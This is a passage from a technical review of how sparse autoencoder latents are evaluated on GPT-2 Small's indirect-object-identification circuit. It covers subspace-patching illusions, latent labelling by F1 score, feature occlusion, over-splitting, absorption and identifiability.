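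The topK experiment is the best answer to this objection. The sparsity level was fixed and only the last checkpoint was available, so the researchers could not search for a version that happened to edit well. TopK SAEs still did better overall than gated ones, so the favourable result is unlikely to be mainly due to selection.

In the 2025 version, Makelov and colleagues trained topK SAEs with 3, 6, 12 and 24 active latents. They used three in the main comparison to match the supervised dictionary, which describes each activation with one IO, one S and one Pos feature. This makes the comparison a fairer test of what SAEs can represent, but less informative about tasks where nobody knows how many features to expect.

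Having only three active latents also makes it easier to score well under the limit on changes, since their weights average one third. A good score at $k = 2$ therefore partly reflects how few latents the SAE uses, and readers need the edit magnitude to tell whether the edit changed only the intended attribute.

The interpretation-agnostic method gives SAEs another advantage, because it chooses latents separately for each prompt, using the target activation to guide the choice. If "IO = Mary" involves different latents in different sentences, the search can pick the ones that work best in each, while the supervised dictionary has to use the same Mary vector in all of them.

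The SAEs in the frozen-decoder control had this same freedom and did much worse, so the freedom is not enough by itself. But the researchers ran that control with vanilla SAEs. A topK SAE with random decoder vectors and three active latents would be a better control for the main result.

In the follow-up, the researchers acknowledged that the method is generous to SAEs, and they compared the latents' directions with the supervised features. The cosine similarities were substantial for IO but fairly low for Pos. They suspected that the SAEs had split Pos over several latents. Gated SAEs gave better edits than vanilla SAEs, but their latents were somewhat less similar to the supervised features. So good control didn't depend on recovering the supervised directions, but this comparison doesn't show whether the same latents work across many prompts.

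The interpretation-aware method tests that more closely, because it ranks latents once for each attribute value and uses the same ranking on every prompt. The gated and topK SAEs are less competitive on this test. But the method has the opposite bias, since an SAE that represents names through overlapping groups may fail it even if those groups allow clean edits.

A fairer way to allow for such groups would be to use one batch of prompts to choose a small set of latents for each name and the strengths at which to add them, then apply both to new prompts without looking at the new prompts' counterfactual activations. With an SAE that passed this test, someone could change Mary to Mike in a new sentence without first running the model on the version with Mike, as they already can with the supervised features.

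## Whether a successful edit shows that the model uses the feature

Using an SAE to change Mary to Mike in a new sentence does not show that GPT-2 Small represents the name with the edited latents. A feature that the model uses must differ between the Mary and Mike prompts when the model runs normally, and later parts of the model must respond to that difference. An edit can work without such a feature by combining one direction that differs between the prompts with another that later parts respond to.

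An edit can change a model's output as intended even when the model doesn't normally use the edited feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They studied subspace patching, which copies an activation's component along a chosen direction from one prompt to another and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

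### The illusion in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, x, is 1 on ABB prompts and −1 on BAB prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. Changing the second, y, would change the answer, but y is 0 on every prompt. Makelov and colleagues call x causally disconnected and y dormant. Patching the whole activation from a BAB prompt, (−1, 0), into an ABB prompt, (1, 0), changes only x, so the output stays the same.

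Now patch only along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The component along $v$ is $-1/\sqrt2$ on the BAB prompt and $1/\sqrt2$ on the ABB prompt, so the patched activation is

$$(1,0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (1,0) + (-1,-1) = (0,-1)$$

The y coordinate is now −1, a value it never has on a real prompt, and the output changes. Patching along either axis alone would not change the output, because nothing uses x and y is 0 on both prompts. Patching along the diagonal changes the output because it turns a difference in x into a change in y.

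The activation in this example could also be described as containing two real position signals that always cancel, so that patching one of them stops them from cancelling. Patching along the other diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, gives (0, 1), so the two patches move y in opposite directions. The geometry alone doesn't determine which description is better.

### The experiment on IOI

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the MLP of layer 8, at the final "to". This MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output. They chose the S name, which the model should give if the two names swapped places. They also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8,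 where they expected a real position signal. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and a template that they had not used in training.

The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so it maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. The MLP direction can therefore be split into a part that the matrix maps to zero and a part that affects its output. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues split the direction in the same way, using the query matrices of the three name mover heads.

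| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Model predicts S |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ignored part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A value above 100% means that the model favours S on average. Patching the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased the difference. As in the two-dimensional example, most of the effect disappeared when the ignored part of the direction was removed, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. The ignored and readable parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split that gives the largest effect in theory.

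The residual direction kept most of its effect without the part that does not affect the name movers' queries. It also had a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the residual direction on ABB and BAB prompts, as expected from the circuit.

Using more dimensions did not remove the illusion. Editing a 100-dimensional MLP subspace removed 62% of the logit difference. This fell to 17% when the researchers separated the ignored and readable parts of the subspace's vectors, so that variation in one could no longer change the other. In the residual stream, the corresponding figures were 190% and 200%.

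Makelov and colleagues also computed a patch with random weights in place of the MLP's own. They trained a new direction in the random MLP's activations and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had, which is strong evidence that the effect depends on where the MLP is, not on what it has learned. An MLP between two communicating heads receives their signal whether or not it uses it, and almost any output matrix can write in the direction that the later head reads.

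They concede that this doesn't rule out real signals that cancel. But they argue that every MLP between two communicating heads would probably contain such a pair, and it would be surprising if all of these MLPs took part in the computation.

### The reply, and how later work reframes it

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations usually vary in directions that later parts of the network ignore, so a good description of a feature may include some of those directions. In their view, the MLP result is a fact about distributed representations.

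They support this with a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used. An input $x$ produces the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the network outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. The third coordinate seems to carry the signal. But Wu and colleagues split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into an ignored part and a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and calculated that the readable part keeps only 20% of the effect. Patching with that part from an input of 5 into an input of 1 would give an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a good direction.

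This calculation has a problem because patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling it would make the loss larger, but patching along the rescaled vector turns the hidden activation (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Patching along the rescaled readable part of the supposedly illusory direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, also gives the full effect, since that part points the same way. The toy network therefore doesn't show that the test rejects good directions, but the test can't identify the bad one there either.

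Makelov and colleagues had also acknowledged that the toy distinction depends on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction look like the real carrier. They replied that MLPs and attention heads have observably different functions in language models, so an explanation that mixes their activations would be less natural.

Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the MLP direction barely worked. The model predicted S in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that a large percentage change in logit difference can reflect a very small change in the model's output. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the logit difference is gone but the prediction is the same. This is a fair warning about the measure, but it does not describe IOI well, because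 the initial logit difference there is 3.5. Removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds in favour of the IO name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that several heads carry the position signal, so one component could matter a great deal without changing the answer by itself.

The two groups largely agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patching changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4% of the time in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether the smaller effect is evidence of how the model normally works.

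Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make that question easier to test by using the effect of patching the whole activation as a reference. A full patch involves no training, so it shows how the difference between the prompts at that location affects the output. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of the full patch, ignoring second-order terms. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the two-dimensional example, the diagonals have equal and opposite effects, and the full patch has none.

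In six small models, DAS directions trained in the usual way had significantly larger effects than the full patch at 16,489 of the 18,221 places the change in the prompt could affect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the full patch, most of the excess disappeared. The usual training favors exaggerated effects, so a larger effect isn't better evidence that a direction is real.

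Comparing a direction's effect with that of the full patch is not enough to identify the illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the residual direction Makelov and colleagues had validated also has a larger effect than its full patch (140.7% versus 123.6%). In the toy network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the full patch, so the comparison would not detect it.

### When the model compensates for an edit

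An edit can also fail even though the model uses the feature, because later parts of the model make up for the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in language models recalling facts and found that another layer often compensated. This self-repair resembles what the backup name movers do in IOI. It also occurred in models trained without dropout, so it doesn't require dropout, which Wang and colleagues suggested as the cause.

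A failed edit to a single head is hard to interpret, because other heads may have supplied the original name, or the edited head may carry too little of the signal. Wu and colleagues found that patching the position signal in any single head of layer 8 never changed the answer as intended. Patching the two most important heads together worked less than 20% of the time.

Makelov and colleagues reduce both problems in their SAE tests by editing a whole cross-section. When they edit the name movers' outputs, they also edit those of the backup name movers, and they insert all the edited outputs together, so these heads can't respond to one another's edits. Negative name movers, other heads and later MLPs can still respond to the edits. But they can respond in the same way when the researchers patch in the true counterfactual activations for comparison, so compensation should affect both runs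 similarly.

### How well SAE edits avoid the illusion

SAE edits have an important advantage over DAS, because SAE training doesn't reward finding directions that change the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument for its own method, which looks for subspaces that vary independently. It argues that the illusion requires two strongly dependent subspaces, which the method's training avoids. The supervised features should also be relatively safe from the illusion, because they are differences between averages. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments outside IOI, patching along such differences had nearly the same effects as full patching.

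The locations edited in the SAE tests also reduce the risk of the illusion. A head's output matrix maps 64 dimensions to 768, so it normally preserves every input direction, whereas the MLP's output matrix has to discard most of its input directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, because no earlier signal at that position can bypass them. The cross-sections in the SAE tests are bottlenecks for the IOI circuit, but not for the whole model. Queries are more exposed to the illusion than head outputs, because a query in a 16-token prompt affects at most 16 attention scores, so at least 48 of its 64 dimensions have no effect on that prompt.

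Every latent in an SAE edit must be active on one of the two real prompts. This sounds like a strong safeguard, but an edit can still combine such latents in a way that never occurs naturally. Return to the two-dimensional example, and suppose that x and y often vary together in web text. An SAE trained on that text might learn the two diagonal directions and their opposites. It would then reconstruct the two prompts exactly:

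$$(1,0) = (0.5,\,0.5) + (0.5,\,-0.5), \qquad (-1,0) = (-0.5,\,-0.5) + (-0.5,\,0.5)$$

Removing the latent that contributes (0.5, 0.5) and adding the one that contributes (−0.5, −0.5) turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). This edit is the illusory patch, and it uses only latents that are active on real prompts.

The problem can't be detected from the size of the edit, because this edit removes half of the reconstruction, while an edit using a better dictionary with one latent for x = 1 would have to remove all of it.

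How the researcher chooses the latents matters more. The interpretation-agnostic search looks for changes that bring the activation close to the true counterfactual, (−1, 0). With two changes, it would choose (0, 0), at a distance of 1, over (0, −1), at a distance of about 1.4. Choosing latents by F1 score would not rule out (0, −1), because all four latents match the position attribute perfectly.

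Comparing each edit with the true patch also helps, because an illusory edit may change the answer when the true patch does not. But edit accuracy depends only on the top token, and the illusory MLP direction in the 2023 experiment made the model predict S just 4.2% of the time, so a test based on the top token would have passed most of those patches. Comparing logit differences as well would catch many more.

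A more direct check is to split an edit's change into a part along the true difference between the two activations and a part perpendicular to it, and then apply each part separately. In the example, the edit's change is (−1, −1) and the true difference is (−2, 0). The part along the true difference, (−1, 0), has no effect, and the perpendicular part, (0, −1), has the whole effect, which would be a clear warning sign. If the effect came mostly from the part along the true difference, that would be much better evidence that the edit uses a difference the model normally responds to.

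For the SAE results on IOI, the illusion is least likely where full patches have large effects and other experiments explain why. IO edits at the name movers' outputs and Pos edits at the S-inhibition heads' outputs meet both conditions. The case against an illusion is weaker for edits to queries. Even at these outputs, there is stronger evidence that the model uses the attribute than that it uses the particular latents an SAE has learned.

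## Testing whether latents have correct meanings

A researcher can edit a model with SAE latents without knowing what any of them stands for, but auditing or debugging a model requires knowing what they mean. An auditor who relies on a latent labelled "the IO name is Mary" needs it to be active exactly when Mary is the IO name and to affect the output accordingly. Makelov and colleagues test this by labelling each latent and checking whether the model depends on the labelled latents.

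### How a latent gets its label

A label is a property that each prompt either has or lacks. Let $A$ be the set of prompts with the property and $F$ the set of prompts on which the latent is active. The label's score combines two fractions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A\cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A\cap F|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

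Makelov and colleagues score many candidate labels for every latent and keep the one with the highest F1. A label can describe the order of the two names, a particular IO or S name, or a name at a position, such as "the IO name is Mary and comes first". Other labels describe a name regardless of its role ("Mary is in the sentence") or the usual gender of the S name. At the name movers' keys and values, the candidates describe only the current token and its position, because nothing distinguishes IO from S until the model reaches the repeated name.

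They also test groups of names by ranking the single-name labels by F1, then scoring the best two together, the best three, and so on up to ten. Adding a name can lower the score, and for many latents the best group has fewer than ten names. In the 2024 version, Makelov and colleagues allowed up to 30 names for full-distribution SAEs. The possible labels must be restricted in some way, because a list of the prompts on which a latent is active would always be a perfect label but would explain nothing.

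A latent active for two equally common names, such as Mary and Mike, scores 0.67 for the label "IO = Mary" but 1 for "Mary or Mike". More generally, a latent active for $m$ equally common names scores $2/(m+1)$ for any one of them, which is 0.5 for three names and 0.18 for ten.

A latent that is active on every prompt also scores 0.67 for the label "the IO name comes first", because half of the prompts fit that label. A very selective latent and one that carries no information can therefore get the same score, so the threshold has to be high for common properties. An F1 of 0.8 guarantees that precision and recall are both at least 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, but a latent labelled "IO = Mary" can still miss a third of the Mary prompts.

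Makelov and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses of F1. It doesn't account for how strongly a latent is active, so a latent that is weakly active everywhere and strongly active only for Mary scores badly. It is also low whenever either precision or recall is low. A latent with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.02 scores only 0.04, even though seeing it active would raise the probability of Mary from 1 in 216 to 1 in 2.

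### The labels across the circuit

Only some latents in the full-distribution SAEs were active on IOI prompts. The number that received a label ranged from 25 to 1,176, depending on the location in the circuit. Makelov and colleagues found broadly similar kinds of labels in the task SAEs.

| Place in the circuit | What the labelled latents mostly track |
|---|---|
| Outputs of duplicate-token heads | S names in 0.1 and 0.10; S names and positions in 3.0 |
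| Outputs of induction heads | Whether the IO name comes first in 5.5 and 5.8; which name comes second in 6.9; a mixture in 5.9 |
| Values and outputs of S-inhibition heads | S names and position, and also gender in 7.3 |
| Queries of name movers | Position |
| Keys of name movers | Position, and names at particular positions |
| Values of name movers | The name at the current token |
| Outputs of name movers | IO names |

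These labels fit Wang and colleagues' account of each head. The agreement is informative because the candidate labels were the same at most places, so the procedure did not force S names to appear in the duplicate-token heads and IO names at the name movers' outputs. The labels for keys and values also fit, since position helps a head find the IO name and the value supplies it. Task SAEs trained on the queries of head 10.0 also learned latents for many IO names, so one entry needs a qualification.

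A label that fits IOI prompts may not describe what a latent does in other text. Makelov and colleagues checked a few latents on web text and found that their meanings mostly carried over, though they call this evidence anecdotal. One latent at a name mover's output was active when the IO name started with "E". In web text it was active just before words starting with "E", earlier words starting with "E" activated it, and its decoder vector raised the logits of such words. However, its best label on IOI prompts was a group of 23 names, with an F1 of 0.86, and only 12 of them start with "E". The others include Andrew, Leo and Keith.

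### Whether the model depends on the labelled latents

To test whether the labelled latents affect the model's output, Makelov and colleagues subtracted every latent with an F1 score below a threshold from each activation and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They then subtracted only the latents above the threshold and compared the drop with that from mean ablation. With the task SAEs and a threshold of 0.6, the model often kept much of its performance when only the higher-scoring latents remained and lost much of it when they were removed.

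This result is encouraging, but the test of the labels is somewhat lenient. Subtracting latents leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation, so some of the preserved performance may come from that error. A threshold of 0.6 would also accept a latent that is active on every prompt, because such a latent scores 0.67 for position.

Another experiment changed latents at the name movers' outputs. The researchers ran the model on a prompt with one IO name, such as Mary, but gave the high-scoring latents the strengths they have on a prompt with Mike. If the labels identify the latents that matter, the model should then predict "Mike". When the researchers changed only the low-scoring latents instead, the model should still predict "Mary". Both tests largely succeeded with a threshold of 0.6. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, changing the high-scoring latents produced the new name much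 less often. However, the model still predicted the original name when every latent except those scoring above 0.8 was changed.

The two results at 0.8 seem to conflict. Changing the high-scoring latents on a Mary prompt combines Mike's high-scoring latents with Mary's low-scoring ones, and so does changing the low-scoring latents on a Mike prompt. If these activations alone determined the answer, it would be "Mike" in both cases or in neither. The results probably differ because the rest of the model is still processing the original prompt and may push the answer towards the original name. This makes an answer easier to preserve than to change, so the drop at higher thresholds is more informative. Latents with imperfect labels evidently carry much of the information about the name.

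Editing attributes with the highest-scoring latents gave mixed results that depended on the type of SAE. But the labelling revealed two patterns in the queries of head 10.0 that editing scores would not have shown.

### Occlusion of the S names

The model relies on both the IO and the S name in the queries of head 10.0, but the task SAEs there learned latents for most IO names and very few S names. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. To check whether poor training settings caused this, they trained SAEs with up to 8,192 latents on 100,000 prompts, for up to 6,000 passes through the data, and varied the L1 penalty by a factor of 100. The table gives the share of names for which at least one latent had an F1 of 0.5 or more, a lower threshold than usual.

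| L1 penalty | IO names, 1,024 latents | IO names, 8,192 latents | S names, 1,024 latents | S names, 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

No setting produced latents for more than 22 S names. A shortage of latents can't be the reason, since even the smallest dictionary had more than twice as many latents as the supervised dictionary had vectors.

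Makelov and colleagues suspected that vector length was responsible, because the supervised IO vectors at this location are slightly longer than the S vectors. The training loss offers some support for this explanation. If a feature of length $m$ is perpendicular to everything else, a latent pointing along it lowers the loss by $(m - \lambda/2)^2$ whenever the feature is present and $m$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the reduction is 6.25 for a feature of length 3 and 2.25 for one of length 2. The reduction therefore grows more than proportionally with the feature's length, and it does not depend on how much the model relies on the feature.

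To test the idea, the researchers subtracted a fraction $\alpha$ of the supervised IO vector from every query and trained new SAEs on the result:

$$a_\alpha(p) = a(p) - \alpha\, u_{\text{IO}}$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs learned fewer latents for IO names and more for S names. All the SAEs used 1,024 latents and an L1 penalty of 0.2, without retuning. The experiment shows that the IO vectors made it harder for the SAEs to learn latents for S names, though shrinking the IO vectors also removes variation that the SAEs would otherwise have to explain.

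A toy model isolated the effect of vector length. Each synthetic activation was the sum of two random vectors, one from a set with the average length of the IO vectors and one from a set with the average length of the S vectors. At an F1 threshold of 0.9, SAEs easily learned a latent for every vector in the longer set but had more trouble with the shorter set. This gap shrank and eventually disappeared at lower thresholds, whereas in GPT-2 Small it was very large even at 0.5. Unequal lengths therefore probably explain some but not all of the occlusion.

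It is also unclear whether the S names are missing from these SAEs or only hard to find. A latent active for four equally common S names scores 0.4 against each of them, so the count would leave it out. An SAE could represent every S name through such groups and still appear to have learned almost none. However, the first vanilla task SAEs failed to edit S at the name movers' queries even when the search ignored labels, which suggests that labelling is not the only problem.

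### Over-splitting of position

In the queries of head 10.0, task SAEs consistently spread Pos over many latents, often ten or more, though a person would expect just one for each of its two values, ABB and BAB. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with the same Pos value. These sets overlapped little, and Makelov and colleagues could find no clear meaning for them.

Such latents get especially low F1 scores. If ten latents divide the ABB prompts evenly, each has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.1, for an F1 of 0.18. Control may be almost as good, because only one of them is active on any one prompt and an edit can exchange it for a BAB latent. But someone reading the order of the names from the SAE would need to know about all ten.

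Chance details of the training run or the prompts don't fully explain the extra latents. Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs that started from different random values, and SAEs trained on different datasets. In both cases, the Pos latents resembled each other more than chance would predict. Even a weak resemblance can exceed chance, so this result doesn't mean that the SAEs learned the same latents.

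A second toy model shows that over-splitting can occur even with unlimited data. Every activation has 100 coordinates and equals either $\mu$ or $-\mu$, plus random noise, where $\mu$ has length 2 and the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate. The two clusters are easy to tell apart. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing along $\mu$ and the other along $-\mu$. SAEs with only two latents learn this dictionary when the L1 penalty is between about 1 and 3.

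A random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best two-latent dictionary across the range of L1 penalties the researchers examined, up to about 7. They drew the encoder vectors at random from a scaled-down copy of the same two clusters, used the same directions for the decoder, and set a common bias so that each latent was active only on activations fairly close to it. Memorisation can't explain the lower loss, because they didn't fit the dictionary to a training set and they estimated its loss on new samples. SAEs they trained with many latents also used many of them.

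The average squared length of an activation is $100 + 4 = 104$. Two latents along the line through $\mu$ can explain at most the part along that line, which is $1 + 4 = 5$, so they leave an error of at least 99. Nearly all of the remaining loss is noise, and a large dictionary can reduce it by using latents that each capture a little of the noise as well as the cluster.

The toy model shows that the loss can cause over-splitting, but not that it did so in head 10.0, because real queries aren't two clusters of evenly spread noise. Makelov and colleagues add that over-splitting isn't necessarily a failure, since a binary attribute may not be part of the best sparse description of the activations.

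### Labels with hidden exceptions

A latent can also match its label well and still have systematic gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the task of identifying a word's first letter, where they could check every case. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 was 0.81, which would pass the IOI threshold. But it was never active on the token "short", although the model could spell the word.

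Another latent, active on variants of "short", represented the first letter in place of the main latent. Its decoder vector contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but the latent was about five times as strongly active. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from its decoder vector, ablating the latent had no significant effect.

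They call this absorption and attribute it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Two separate latents describe the token with a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them is just as accurate with a strength of only $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, as long as the general latent stays off, so the penalty favors it. In a toy model with four known features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with a more general feature, its latent absorbed the general feature. Because the true features were known, a poor choice of human concepts can't explain this result.

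Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They distinguish absorption from feature splitting, in which a general latent divides into narrower ones that are still easy to identify, such as separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l". Splitting of this kind only makes a label narrower, but absorption makes it wrong in cases that its reader would not suspect.

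IOI has the same nested structure, because every prompt with Mary as the IO name also has a woman's name as the IO name. An SAE could absorb gender into the latents for individual names, so any general gender latent would fail to activate on some prompts where it should. With complete labels, a researcher can at least measure the latent's recall and find those prompts.

Ordinary text has no list of the places where a latent should activate, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, approximate recall. They have a language model write ten texts similar to ones that activate a latent, then measure how many of the new texts also activate it. In an SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they examined had automatic interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

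About 6% of the latents that looked clearest had large gaps. Human judges confirmed that the texts were suitable. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of held-back real examples. The rate across the whole SAE may be higher or lower, because the method excluded 79% of latents at this size, many of them rare. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider, so using a wider SAE doesn't make labels more reliable.

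### Whether there is one correct set of latents

All of these tests assume that it makes sense to ask what a latent means. If another equally good SAE would divide the same activations differently, a label describes one SAE's way of dividing them rather than a unit of the model.

Leask and colleagues (2025) argue that latents are not basic units. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises their work as showing that many latents are approximately sparse mixtures of a smaller set of "meta-latents", which come from training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. It adds that larger dictionaries often contain narrower versions of existing latents instead of new concepts. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from earlier work with this method, in which a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts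 with E".

Sparsity also pushes SAEs towards such compounds. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a single latent for "red triangle", which can reconstruct the activations as well as separate latents for "red" and "triangle" but with fewer active latents. The extreme case in IOI is a single latent for each combination of IO, S and Pos. Dictionary size and penalty strength therefore partly determine whether "Mary" is one latent, part of a group or a compound of smaller pieces, and none of these is obviously correct.

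Even with those settings fixed, two training runs may disagree. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same decoder vectors and nearly the same activation strengths on every input, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that agreement on the vectors doesn't guarantee agreement on the strengths, because for some dictionaries any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

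A small example shows how this can happen. Take the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), ignoring their lengths. Each of these sums reconstructs the activation (3, 1) exactly with two active latents:

$$3(1,0)+(0,1) \;=\; 2(1,0)+(1,1) \;=\; 2(1,1)+(1,-1) \;=\; (3,1)$$

An F1 label depends on when a latent is active, so two SAEs with identical dictionaries could get different labels. Nelson and colleagues prove that the strengths become nearly unique under certain conditions, mainly that vectors occurring together are close to perpendicular. They report that modified topK SAEs designed with this in mind are more stable and reconstruct better than standard ones.

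They describe agreement between runs as a precondition for finding the true features, which seems right, since two conflicting answers can't both be true. But agreement doesn't show that the features are correct. If absorption lowers the training loss, every run may learn latents with the same gaps. Likewise, if over-splitting lowers the loss, every run may split features in the same way, which could explain why Pos latents from different runs are similar.

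### Failures of the SAE or the wrong human concepts

The groups of names best support the view that human attributes are the wrong units. They allow edits, they are often easy to describe, and the model's behaviour does not require a separate vector for every name.

Occlusion is harder to excuse this way. The queries of head 10.0 depend about equally on the S name and the IO name, and the supervised vectors capture both. An SAE that represents one name clearly and the other poorly misrepresents what the head uses, regardless of which units the model itself has.

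For Pos, the evidence also suggests that the SAE is responsible for the split, but less firmly. A single pair of supervised vectors is enough to edit position, so the model doesn't appear to need ten versions of it. The many small latents could still reflect real differences between prompts that share an order. A direct test would be to swap one ABB latent for another and measure the effect on head 10.0's attention. If the attention stayed the same, the split would be a product of the training loss, whereas a change would mean that the human attribute is too coarse.

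## Other experiments with dictionary features on IOI

The tests in *Towards Principled Evaluations* take IO, S and Pos as given and measure how well a dictionary handles them. Other groups have used the same task to study how few latents carry the answer, or whether latents could explain a signal in the circuit that nobody had understood. Others compared SAEs with ways of dividing up an activation that take less compute.

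### How few features move the output

Huben and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments. They edited the 1,024-dimensional residual stream at layer 11 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. They trained their SAEs on about 7 million activations from the Pile, a large public collection of text, so these are full-distribution SAEs.

One of their prompts is "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The counterfactual prompt has Vanessa in place of Bob. The researchers ran the model on both prompts and encoded the activations at every token. Then they ran the original prompt again and changed a chosen set $K$ of latents at every token position $i$:

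$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j\in K}\big(g_{i,j}-f_{i,j}\big)\,d_j$$

Here $f_{i,j}$ is the strength of latent $j$ on the original prompt and $g_{i,j}$ its strength on the counterfactual one. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the patched model's predictions $z$ and its predictions $y$ on the counterfactual prompt:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z\,\|\,y)=\sum_t z_t\log\frac{z_t}{y_t}$$

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so it is a stricter measure than edit accuracy. Suppose the model gives "Vanessa" a probability of 50% on the counterfactual prompt, and all other tokens are grouped together. An edit that raises the probability of "Vanessa" to 90% gets the top token right but has a divergence of 0.37. An edit that raises it to 55% has a divergence of only 0.005.

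Huben and colleagues decided which latents to patch first by ranking them with ACDC, an existing circuit-finding algorithm, using the average divergence over 50 prompts. They did the same for two alternatives: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and a dictionary trained with no sparsity penalty.

The sparse dictionaries reached a given divergence with fewer patched features than PCA, and with smaller changes to the activations. The dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that the advantage comes from sparsity and not from training an autoencoder alone. The paper gives these results as curves, without a table of values.

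A stronger sparsity penalty also kept dictionaries from getting as close to the target, however many latents the researchers patched. This is because patching every latent adds only the difference between the two reconstructions, so anything the SAE fails to reconstruct keeps its original value. Patching a full set of principal components at every token copies the whole activation, which must reproduce the target exactly. So PCA is better if the number of features is unlimited, and the SAE is better only for small edits.

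The experiment measures compactness well but reveals little about the mechanism. The edit covers every token, including "Bob" itself, where the residual stream holds the word's identity. An edit there can succeed by turning Bob into Vanessa before later heads read the name, which is close to changing the name in the prompt. The counterfactual prompts also change only the IO name, so the experiment doesn't test whether the latents separate IO from S and Pos.

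The counts are also hard to compare with those of Makelov and colleagues, who choose latents separately for each prompt, whereas Huben and colleagues use one ranking for all 50 prompts. If every prompt had a different pair of names and the SAE had one latent per name, a complete edit would need 100 latents in $K$, but the same dictionary could pass Makelov and colleagues' test with two per prompt. On the other hand, Huben and colleagues count a latent only once even if it changes at several tokens.

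### What the position signal represents

At the second mention of the repeated name, the duplicate-token and induction heads output information about where the first mention was, but Wang and colleagues could not say what form that information takes. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used SAE latents to find out in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*.

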